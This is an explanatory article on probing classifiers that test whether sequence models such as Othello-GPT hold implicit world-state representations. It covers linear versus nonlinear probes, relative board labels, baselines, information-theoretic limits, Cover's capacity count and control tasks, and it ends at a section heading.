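# Probing hidden activations for implicit world models: what probes can and cannot show

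## Sequence models, activations and probes

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds as it processes an input. A researcher records the numbers a trained network computes, then trains a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a chosen fact from those numbers alone. Computational linguists took up the method in the mid-2010s to look for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. More recently, researchers have looked for facts about the situation behind a sequence, such as the positions of pieces on a board, the location of a city, or the contents of a box after the events of a story.

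The networks never receive these facts as labels. They are trained only to continue sequences, and researchers disagree about whether this training can produce anything like a picture of the board or a map.

### From tokens to activations

A sequence model takes in a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and gives a probability to every candidate for the next one. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a sequence model on the board game Othello. Their model, Othello-GPT, has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. After each prediction during training, the model's weights are adjusted to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure refers to a board or, for a language model, to the things the words are about.

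Most of these models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the sequence, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there. If h stands for the vectors and ℓ for the number of the layer, the computation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is

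h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))
h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

with a rescaling step left out for simplicity. Because every layer adds and none overwrites, there is a running vector at each position, the residual stream, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written so far. In a next-token predictor a mask hides later positions from earlier ones, so the vector at move 20 depends only on moves 1 to 20. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total.

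In probing, an activation is the vector at one token and one layer. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each activation has 512 entries, so a transcript of 50 moves yields 400 vectors. People can't interpret these vectors by looking at them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) try to have another language model describe them in prose. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a few features from a large dictionary. With a probe, unlike both of these methods, the researcher decides beforehand which fact to look for.

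### What a probe is

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard formal description. The original model is frozen, so the experiment doesn't change its weights. The probing dataset consists of pairs (h, y), where h is an activation from a chosen layer and y is the label for the fact of interest, such as "black", "white" or "empty" for one square. The researcher fits a function g on part of the dataset so that g(h) is close to y, then scores g on the rest.

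For a fact with a few possible values, the linear probe is

g(h) = softmax(Wh)

where W is a table of weights with one row per value. Each row yields a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and the largest sum wins. Many versions add a constant to each sum. If the fact is a quantity, such as a latitude, the weighted sum is itself the prediction and there is no softmax. The usual nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between:

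g(h) = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

Here W₂ computes several intermediate sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ combines the results. This extra step lets the probe express conditions such as "one of these two signals but not both", which no single weighted sum can capture. It also means the probe could compute the fact itself rather than read it from the activations, and researchers disagree about how much computation a probe should be allowed.

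Linear probes of this kind go back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), although Belinkov traces similar experiments on word vectors to 2015. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, the probes' error at naming the object in the picture fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the sixteenth.

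That result looks paradoxical because later layers compute everything from earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about the input image than its pixels did. Alain and Bengio explain it using a picture of a lion. The raw bytes of the image file hold at least as much information as the picture on the screen, but only the picture lets a person recognize the lion quickly. Likewise, a probe measures whether a fact is present in a form that that kind of probe can pick up. So "decodable" always needs a qualifier, such as "by a linear probe", and a poor score is only weak evidence that the fact is absent, since it may be present in another form.

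### Reading the score

Accuracy is the share of held-out cases that the probe gets right. It flatters probes when one label dominates. Suppose a fact is true in 5 cases out of 100, and a probe flags 8 cases as true, 4 of them correctly. It has made five mistakes and scores 95%, exactly what it would score by answering "false" every time. The F1 score separates the two. It combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are true, here 4/8) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe flags, here 4/5) as

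F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 0.62 for this probe and to zero for the one that always answers "false".

Probes that predict quantities are usually scored by R², which equals 1 minus the probe's summed squared error divided by the summed squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. On held-out data the value can fall far below zero. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), a study of networks that plan a simulated pushing task, linear probes for the state of the scene scored 0.90 on one network and −6.14 on a variant whose training had degenerated. The four variants that trained properly all scored 0.89 or 0.90, yet their success at the task ranged from 49% to 93%, so the probe's score did not distinguish the good planners from the mediocre ones.

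Even a well-chosen score means little in isolation. Belinkov imagines a probe that reaches 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. A random-network baseline provides part of the answer. The researcher builds the same architecture, leaves its weights at their random starting values, and trains the same kind of probe on its activations. Such a probe often does rather well. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that passing the images through untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Random weights scramble the input without destroying its information, and the ReLU steps produce new combinations that the probe can use. Only the margin over this baseline can be attributed to training. The margin does not show what the network learned, since a network that had learned only which words tend to occur together would also beat the baseline.

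### Surface statistics or the process behind them

World states became an attractive target for probes because of a dispute over what networks learn from next-token prediction. Li, Hopkins and colleagues ask whether a network memorizes surface statistics, a long list of correlations among tokens, or relies on an internal representation of the process that generates the sequences.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, surveys the debate over whether language models understand. Sceptics call the models "stochastic parrots" that recombine fragments of their training text, and point to failures on tasks that people find easy. If they are right, models that perform well may fail on inputs unlike their training data. Proponents reply that the models solve many problems nobody trained them to solve, and that some real grasp of the subject is the best explanation.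 Arguments from size have not settled the matter. Freeborn recounts experiments in which networks able to memorize random labels perfectly also generalized well from real ones, contrary to the earlier expectation that networks large enough to memorize their training data would do only that.

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell grants that something in Othello-GPT tracks the board, but she suspects that it is a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that usually combine to give the right answer. She suggests that people have too little memory for so many rules and must find compact abstractions, whereas a large network does not have to.

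We cannot decide between these views by measuring performance, because they differ over how a network achieves it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that tracks a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. It would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game. This is why researchers look inside networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also think it possible that many networks combine a world model with assorted shortcuts.

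Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers expect a model's written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as the model solves more of a problem without putting its steps into words, which makes monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent. A probe that detects something may be enough to raise an alarm, but explaining or correcting the behaviour requires knowing whether the model acts on what the probe detects.

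### Two meanings of "world model"

Some of the disagreement is verbal. In work on probing sequence models, a world model is usually a representation of the current state. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes it as a representation or mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves the world's structure. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make this precise. Let w be the full situation, α(w) the input it gives rise to, f₁ the network's computation up to some layer, and φ(w) a simplified description of the situation, such as a floor plan for a real living room. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function g with

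g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

at least to a good approximation. The function g is a probe. Their definition deliberately leaves out any ability to simulate what would happen next.

In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting, a world model takes the present state and a possible action and predicts the next state, so that a planner can test actions before committing to one. Designers usually build this component on purpose, but what its internal vectors contain is still an open question, so researchers also use probes here. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for example, fits a separate probe for each coordinate of a simulator's true state and compares its error with that of a control trained on shuffled targets.

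*Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) first measures how well linear probes decode the true variables of an environment from a network's hidden state. It then replaces the network's input from the environment with the network's own predictions, and measures how fast those predictions drift from the truth. The probes in this study also help to train the network, whereas Alain and Bengio's probes only measure it. Mitchell's definition of a world model requires more than a decodable state. The model must capture something causal and abstract, in a form that takes little work to use.

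The word "implicit" narrows the matter to representations of the state that arose although nobody trained the network on the state itself.

### Four claims about a state

Even for a single state, "the network has a world model" can be a weak claim or a much stronger one. For example, an attendant might work at a car park with fifty spaces where she cannot see the cars. She hears a high tone when a car enters and a low tone when one leaves, and her job is to predict the next tone. She keeps a notebook. The world state is the number of cars inside. Knowing it would help her predict the next tone, because no car can enter when the car park is full or leave when it is empty.

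The state is *decodable* if a colleague can work out the number of cars from the notebook. For a network, the evidence is that a stated kind of probe scores well on held-out data.

However, the notebook might only list the tones. The colleague could still count them, but the attendant would have contributed nothing. The state is *learned* only if it is easier to read from the notebook than from the tones themselves, as it would be from a running total. Showing this requires comparing the network with an untrained one and with simpler sources of the same information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that no function as simple as the probe can produce the same readout directly from the input. They cite a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens that shows why this condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If a system of n variables evolves by a fixed smooth rule, then under mild conditions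 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A network trained on such readings could therefore contain that copy merely by retaining its recent input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also exclude cases in which the output reveals the state, as when a network trained to label sentiment represents sentiment.

The attendant may keep a running total without using it. Perhaps she goes by the time of day and never looks at her notes. To find out, someone has to change the total from 43 to 50 without telling her and see whether she stops predicting arrivals. The equivalent for a network is an intervention, an edit to its activations in the middle of a computation. No probe score can substitute for this test. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the problem to throwing block letters into a pond.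 Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

Finally, the attendant may use her total but keep it inaccurately. A car park that starts empty holds one car after a single arrival, and also after three arrivals and two departures. If only the number of cars matters, her prediction of the next tone should be the same after either history. Each arrival should also raise her total by exactly one. The state is *consistent* if both conditions hold. Testing them means comparing different histories that lead to the same number of cars and checking each update against the true rules. An average score over ordinary mornings will not reveal the problem if she loses count only when cars come and go in an unusual order.

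## Choosing what to decode: the Othello board

In the car park, the fact to look for was obvious because the whole state is a single number. But a board position can be described in several equally correct ways, and a researcher has to pick one before training a probe. For Othello, changing the description raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6% on the same network's activations.

### The game and the network

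Two players, black and white, share a board of 64 squares. Four discs, two of each colour, fill the centre at the start, and black moves first. A player must place a disc so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move must pass, and the game ends when neither side can move.

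Under these rules, occupied squares are much easier to work out from a list of moves than the colours of their discs. The four central squares start occupied, and any other square becomes occupied when its token appears in the list and stays occupied. A disc's colour depends on who placed it and on every later move that flipped it, sometimes from the far side of the board. A short program can replay the moves and label all 64 squares without error, so bad labels cannot explain a probe's mistakes.

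Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. They also trained a version on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, in which people were trying to win. On games held out from training, the move given the highest probability was illegal in 0.01% of cases for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for a network with untrained weights.

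The network might simply have stored its training games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Othello's four possible opening moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The new network's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never received. Some of the boards in these games can also arise from other openings, but the network receives only moves, so it could not have looked the boards up. The test rules out storage of whole games, but the network could still have learned a large stock of narrow rules about which moves tend to be legal.

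### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues labelled each square "black", "white" or "empty", as most people would, and trained linear and nonlinear probes at every layer. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong, for the network trained on random games and for an untrained one.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, trained network |
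|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

To judge these numbers we need to know what a probe could score with very little information. After t moves, t + 4 squares hold a disc. Averaged over a game, that is slightly more than half the board, so a probe that always answers "empty" is wrong about 53% of the time. (Li and colleagues give this figure in their main text. A footnote gives the error as 47%, which is really the accuracy.)

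Probes on the untrained network make only half as many mistakes as that, because random weights still give every move its own vector. Attention with random weights blends the vectors of earlier moves into the current one, and a probe can learn to detect whether a particular square's vector is part of the blend. This is enough to separate occupied squares from empty ones, a distinction that Li and colleagues point out is a linear function of the moves. A probe that made this distinction perfectly but guessed colours at random would be wrong on half of the occupied squares, or about 26.5% of all squares. The errors on the untrained network range from 25.4% to 28.9%, about what we would expect if the probes could detect which squares were occupied but almost nothing about colour.

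The linear probe's error on the trained network never fell below 20%, and was only five to seven points lower than on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe's error fell to 1.7%. Extra capacity alone cannot explain this, because on the untrained network the nonlinear probe gained at most 2.5 points over the linear one. If the probe's hidden layer had been working out the flips from a record of the moves, it should have had some success on the untrained network too. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". For the championship version, the lowest error was 9.4% with a nonlinear probe and 23.6% with a linear one.

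### Mine, yours or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reused the weights Li and colleagues had released but changed the probe's labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. An unflipped black disc is therefore "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer on 1,000 held-out games. The best linear probe in their comparison that used the labels "black", "white" and "empty" reached 75.0%.

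The improvement appears in more than one trained network. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and scored linear probes with both sets of labels. Accuracy with the colour labels stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer. With the relative labels, it rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth, as would be expected if successive layers add to a partly finished board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) also obtained 99% with linear probes and relative labels in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, which is mainly about a probe that factors the board into squares and owners.

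Nanda and colleagues also report a linear probe on an untrained network, which scored between 34% and 37%. We should not treat the gap of more than 60 points between this baseline and the 99.6% as the effect of training. Li and colleagues' linear probes on an untrained network were right 71% to 73% of the time. Nanda and colleagues do not state which labels their baseline used, but a difference in labels could not explain why it is so much lower. Both schemes include "empty" as a label, and a probe that always answered "empty" would score about 47%. There must be some other difference in how Nanda and colleagues trained or scored this probe.

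A better baseline in the same paper is 61.8%, the score from guessing the most common label for each square at each move number. This baseline is about the same whether squares are labelled by colour or by owner. The same player nearly always moves at a given move number, so switching between the two only renames the labels.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses a stricter baseline. He trained predictors on a summary of the moves that included which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored all flips. With colour labels, a linear predictor reached 76% and the best nonlinear one reached 80%. A linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations reached only 74.5%, and a predictor given both the summary and the activations did no better than one given the summary alone. So the linear colour probe provides no evidence that the network works out flips, even though it beats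 the untrained baseline in Li and colleagues' results. With relative labels, predictors that used the summary reached at most 81%, far below the 98.6% reached by the linear probe on the activations.

A network could also hold more than one copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test for this. A linear probe after the fifth layer read the board with 99.4% accuracy. When the researchers deleted the directions that the probe used from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy fell to 33%. They take this as confirmation that the network has only one representation of the board. The result is evidence against a second linear copy at that layer, but a linear probe could not have found a nonlinear one.

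### Why a linear probe misses the colour

A network can represent a board linearly even when a linear probe for colour fails. For one occupied square, let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour is then r × t, where +1 stands for black and −1 for white.

| Owner of the disc | Turn | r | t | r × t | Colour |
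|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| player to move | black | +1 | +1 | +1 | black |
| player to move | white | +1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | black | −1 | +1 | −1 | white |
| opponent | white | −1 | −1 | +1 | black |

Suppose that an activation contains r and t, each along its own direction. A linear probe for colour computes a·r + b·t + c, where a, b and c are numbers it learns, and answers "black" when the result is positive. To get the two black cases right, it needs

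a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0

Adding these gives 2c > 0. To get the two white cases right, it needs

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0

and adding these gives 2c < 0. Since c cannot be both positive and negative, no weighted sum classifies all four cases.

Some weighted sums, such as r + t − 1, get three of the four cases right, but ordinary training will not usually find them. Among the black cases, r is +1 once and −1 once, and the same is true among the white cases. This also holds for t, so neither r nor t alone gives any information about the colour. If the four cases are equally common, the standard training loss for a classifier is lowest when a, b and c are all zero, so the probe does no better than chance on colour. If such a probe detected empty squares perfectly, it would be right on the 47% of squares that are empty and on half of the remaining 53%, or about 73.5% overall.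 The linear colour probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Hazineh and colleagues scored about 75%, and those of Li and colleagues scored nearly 80%. Weaker clues, such as who first placed the disc, could explain why these scores are above 73.5%.

A nonlinear probe avoids the problem. The expression

ReLU(r + t) + ReLU(−r − t) − 1

equals +1 when r and t agree and −1 when they differ, which is exactly r × t. Two hidden units per square are enough to compute it. The nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues could therefore have been combining two facts that were each available in linear form. If so, the nonlinearity they found lay in the relation between the network's description of the board and theirs.

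This explanation requires that a probe can read whose turn it is as well as who owns each square. Baldwin (2024) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a student report on a new copy of Othello-GPT trained on 5 million games. A linear probe read whose turn it was with more than 99% accuracy. Holding the turn fixed also tests the explanation. Baldwin recounts that Nanda first demonstrated the linear board representation by training a probe only on alternate moves. If it is always black's turn, t is always +1 and the colour equals r, so a linear probe can read even the labels "black" and "white".

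Players don't always alternate in Othello, because a player with no legal move must pass. Nanda and colleagues switched their labels at every move, while Baldwin based each label on the player actually due to move. Passes are too rare to have much effect on an average over whole games, but they can be hard for the network because its input doesn't mark them. In Garg's test, Othello-GPT predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of those following a pass. A study of positions following a pass would need Baldwin's labels.

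In hindsight, the relative description suits the task better. Swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a network that only has to predict legal moves can use the same computations for both sides. The relative description is also easy to compute from the input, because each player's moves occupy every second token. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, that attend only to one player's moves. In the third and fourth layers of the network that Hazineh and colleagues trained, nearly all attention is limited to one player's moves in this way.

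### Smaller networks and other architectures

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Othello-GPT. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the larger networks. Linear probes with relative labels were about 91% accurate after the first layer of a deeper network, and they did about as well after the first layer of the one-layer networks. This is about ten points higher than Garg obtained without any flips, though the two studies used different networks and games. A single layer can apparently account for some of the flips. The board's role in such a small network is less clear, because editing the board did not change the predicted moves as it did in deeper networks.

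In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard extended the experiment to seven language models with different architectures, among them GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2. They based their case on whether one network's learned features could be matched with another's without labelled examples, rather than on the accuracy of probes trained on labelled boards. The matching accuracies they reported, of up to 99%, are not comparable with Nanda and colleagues' 99.6%. If two networks' features match, both may have learned only the layout of the board, such as which squares are neighbours. That layout is the same in every game, whereas a probe for the board has to identify which discs are on it now. The agreement makes it less likely that the results for Othello-GPT are a quirk of one architecture, but it is weaker evidence that the other networks represent where the discs are.

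### Searching for a description, and reading a failure

Nanda and colleagues call the mistake that their result exposed "projecting our preconceptions". The obvious remedy is to try several descriptions of the state. The training task can suggest candidates. If a network predicts moves, for example, researchers can ask which facts about the board decide whether a move is legal. Another option is to describe what the latest move changed. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which discs it had flipped, and the probes reached an F1 score of 0.97.

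The search has to cover layers and token positions as well. Li and colleagues' linear probe did best after the third layer and their nonlinear probe after the seventh, so a study of only one layer could have missed the better result. Accuracy also varies within a game, which an average over all moves would not show. Li and colleagues found that moderately sized nonlinear probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. In the tests by Nanda and colleagues, accuracy fell towards the end of the game.

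Testing three descriptions at eight layers gives 24 scores, and the highest will be partly luck if the same games are used both to choose the best probe and to report its accuracy. Garg fitted the probes on 60% of his games, used another 20% to choose the layer, and scored the chosen probe once on the remaining 20%. This precaution hardly affects the conclusion in Othello, because the gap between the two sets of labels is about 25 points and more games can always be generated. It could change the conclusion of a study with a few hundred labelled examples and a gap of two or three points.

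A high score for a newly chosen fact also needs a baseline, because the fact may follow from something else the network represents. Baldwin generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the legal move that best suited this preference 80% of the time. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy in a network trained on these games, but the same kind of probe reached 93% in a network trained only on unbiased games. The second network's training did not encourage it to represent such preferences, but discs pile up near the favoured corner, so a probe that can read the board can use their positions to identify the corner. Only the six-point difference suggests that the first network had learned something about the players.

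Whether a fact counts as linearly represented depends on how we describe it. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects, in which one neuron's value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for distance would call this a nonlinear representation, while one who notices that Newton's law uses the squared distance would call the same neuron's representation linear.

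The failed linear probe of Li and colleagues showed that a weighted sum of the activation's entries could not predict disc colour well when both players' turns were pooled. Their description of the representation as essentially nonlinear is correct for colour but wrong for ownership. Anyone who had tried only the linear probe might have drawn the worse conclusion that the network does not track the discs at all. When a probe fails, the fact may be missing, but it may also be present under another description, at another layer or position, or in a form that this kind of probe cannot decode. The probe may also have had too little training data.

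When a probe fails to find a feature, it helps to check whether the same method can find a simpler one that should be there. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes distinguished empty from occupied Othello squares with 98.9% accuracy immediately after the first attention layer. A probe that detects occupied squares almost perfectly but colours at little better than chance is evidently working, so the next thing to question is the choice of labels.

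## Choosing the probe and limiting its capacity

In Othello, a probe with a hidden layer made up for a poor choice of labels, because it could combine the owner of a disc with whose turn it was. But using a large probe every time is risky, because a large enough probe can succeed on almost anything. It can compute the fact from whatever record of the input the activations contain, and can also memorize the answers to its training examples.

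### The information argument

A list of Othello moves determines the board, so anything that preserves the list also preserves the board. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this kind of observation into a general argument about probing. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, the average number of bits it takes to state an unknown value. If T is the fact and R the activation, the mutual information between them is

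I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the fact that remains once the activation is known.

A network computes R from its input S alone. Computation cannot add information (the data-processing inequality), so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If different inputs always produce different activations, the input can in principle be recovered from the activation, so the inequality also applies in the other direction and the two quantities are equal. Pimentel and colleagues consider this condition mild because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to be exactly the same. They ignore rounding, but an activation in Othello-GPT has far more bits than it would need to represent each input differently. A list of 60 moves takes at most 60 × log₂ 60, or about 354 bits, while the activation's 512 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, take up 16,384.

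The moves determine the state of the board, so any activation that preserves the moves determines it too. This is true at every layer, whether or not the network has been trained. We therefore can't use the mutual information between activations and the board to find out whether a network has learned to track the board.

The same reasoning favours large probes. A probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information,

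I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

where H_q is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so anyone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the best probe available, whatever its size. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory, BERT cannot contain less information about parts of speech than fastText. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages, although they trained 50 deep probes for each estimate and kept the best. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. They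 attribute such results to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. The score therefore still depended on how easily a probe could extract the information, and they recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) addresses limited data by measuring how much information an ideal learner could extract from a dataset of a given size. It found that with very few examples, the learner got less information about the labels by using BERT's vectors than by ignoring them and predicting from the labels' overall frequencies.

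### How many labelings a linear probe can fit

Even linear probes can store answers. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labelings that a weighted sum can reproduce. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort n points into two classes. In d dimensions, a hyperplane through the origin can separate the classes in

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

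of them. The points must be in general position, which means that no d of them lie on a common hyperplane through the origin.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so

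C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labelings, or half. The fraction is also half whenever n = 2d, because the bracket then contains the first d of 2d binomial coefficients, which by symmetry add up to half of the total.

A linear probe on Othello-GPT's 512-dimensional activations can fit any two-class labeling of 512 examples in general position and half of all labelings of 1,024. By Orhan's normal approximation, the fraction it can fit drops sharply around that halfway point, from about 99% for 950 examples to about 1% for 1,100. Adding a constant to the probe effectively adds one dimension, which hardly changes these figures.

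Suppose a large model has activations with 8,192 entries and a researcher has labelled 4,000 sentences. A linear probe can fit every possible binary labeling of those sentences, including one produced by coin flips, so a perfect score on the training sentences is no evidence that the activations encode the labelled property. Even with 16,384 sentences, the probe could fit half of all possible labelings.

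Testing on held-out sentences would expose the coin flips, since the probe would get only half of them right. It doesn't solve every problem, though, because many different hyperplanes fit a small training set. Cover called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that fit the training data put it in one class and some put it in the other. For random labels in many dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until n exceeds 2d, and his formula implies that about one in nine is still ambiguous at n = 10d. Real activations usually cluster by class, which Cover left out of his analysis, so a probe may generalize well from far fewer examples. But when examples are scarce, the training procedure determines which hyperplane the probe uses, so a penalty on large weights can change the result as much as a change of layer.

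Cover's count also applies to some curved boundaries, with a capacity of two examples per adjustable weight. A probe that uses the squares and pairwise products of 512 entries, as well as the entries themselves, has 131,841 weights. It can fit half of all labelings of about 264,000 examples, compared with about 1,000 for a probe that uses only the entries.

### Control tasks and selectivity

The count describes an idealized probe on points in general position. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a particular probe can memorize from real activations. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. The steps are:

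1. For each word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, using the tags' real frequencies.
2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags.
4. Subtract its held-out accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

The result is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

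The network cannot have learned tags assigned to words at random, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences. Most words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences, so the probe only has to identify each word and output the tag it memorized. This memorization also raises accuracy on held-out data, so ordinary held-out accuracy cannot reveal it.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers that use context. The table gives percentages for the first of these.

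| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 weighted sums | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally good at the real task. The large hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on that task and by more than 21 points on the random tags, so most of its capacity is of no use for parts of speech. Dropout, a common regularization method that switches off random units during training, didn't help, and the selectivity of the large nonlinear probe fell slightly, to 4.1. Smaller hidden layers, a penalty on large weights and fewer training sentences all improved selectivity for some settings.

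The linear probe is not always the better choice. On the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and one with a hidden layer reached 92.3%. The simplest probe seems unable to extract some of the grammatical structure. But the probe with a hidden layer also scored 93.0% on the control version of this task, so its accuracy alone is weak evidence that ELMo encodes the structure.

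Selectivity is harder to interpret when the activations change. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the real tags in ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than in its first, but its selectivity rose to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on a representation of grammar. If so, the control score depends on the layer as well as the probe.

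Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, confirmed that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. They ran a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. With random weights, accuracy on the random tags fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a nonlinear probe and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear one. Replacing the weights should have made no difference if the control measured only the probe's ability to memorize. A low control score may therefore mean that the probe has little capacity or that the activations make words hard to tell apart. Selectivity is a fair way to compare probes on the same activations, but it may be unreliable for comparing layers or networks.

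Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity itself. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favors probes that memorize badly, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the nonlinear probe often tagged singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe had combined separate signs of a plural and of a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe made fewer mistakes overall, and so misrepresented the network less. Both points can be true, because combining features may help a probe tag words more accurately while making it a less faithful guide to how the network represents them.

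A control task for a world state must assign random labels to something that recurs between training and test data. Whole Othello boards rarely recur after the opening, so if we gave each board a random label, every probe would score at chance on new games. We could instead give each possible latest move a random label, but the task would then mainly measure how easily a probe can identify that move.

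### Charging for effort

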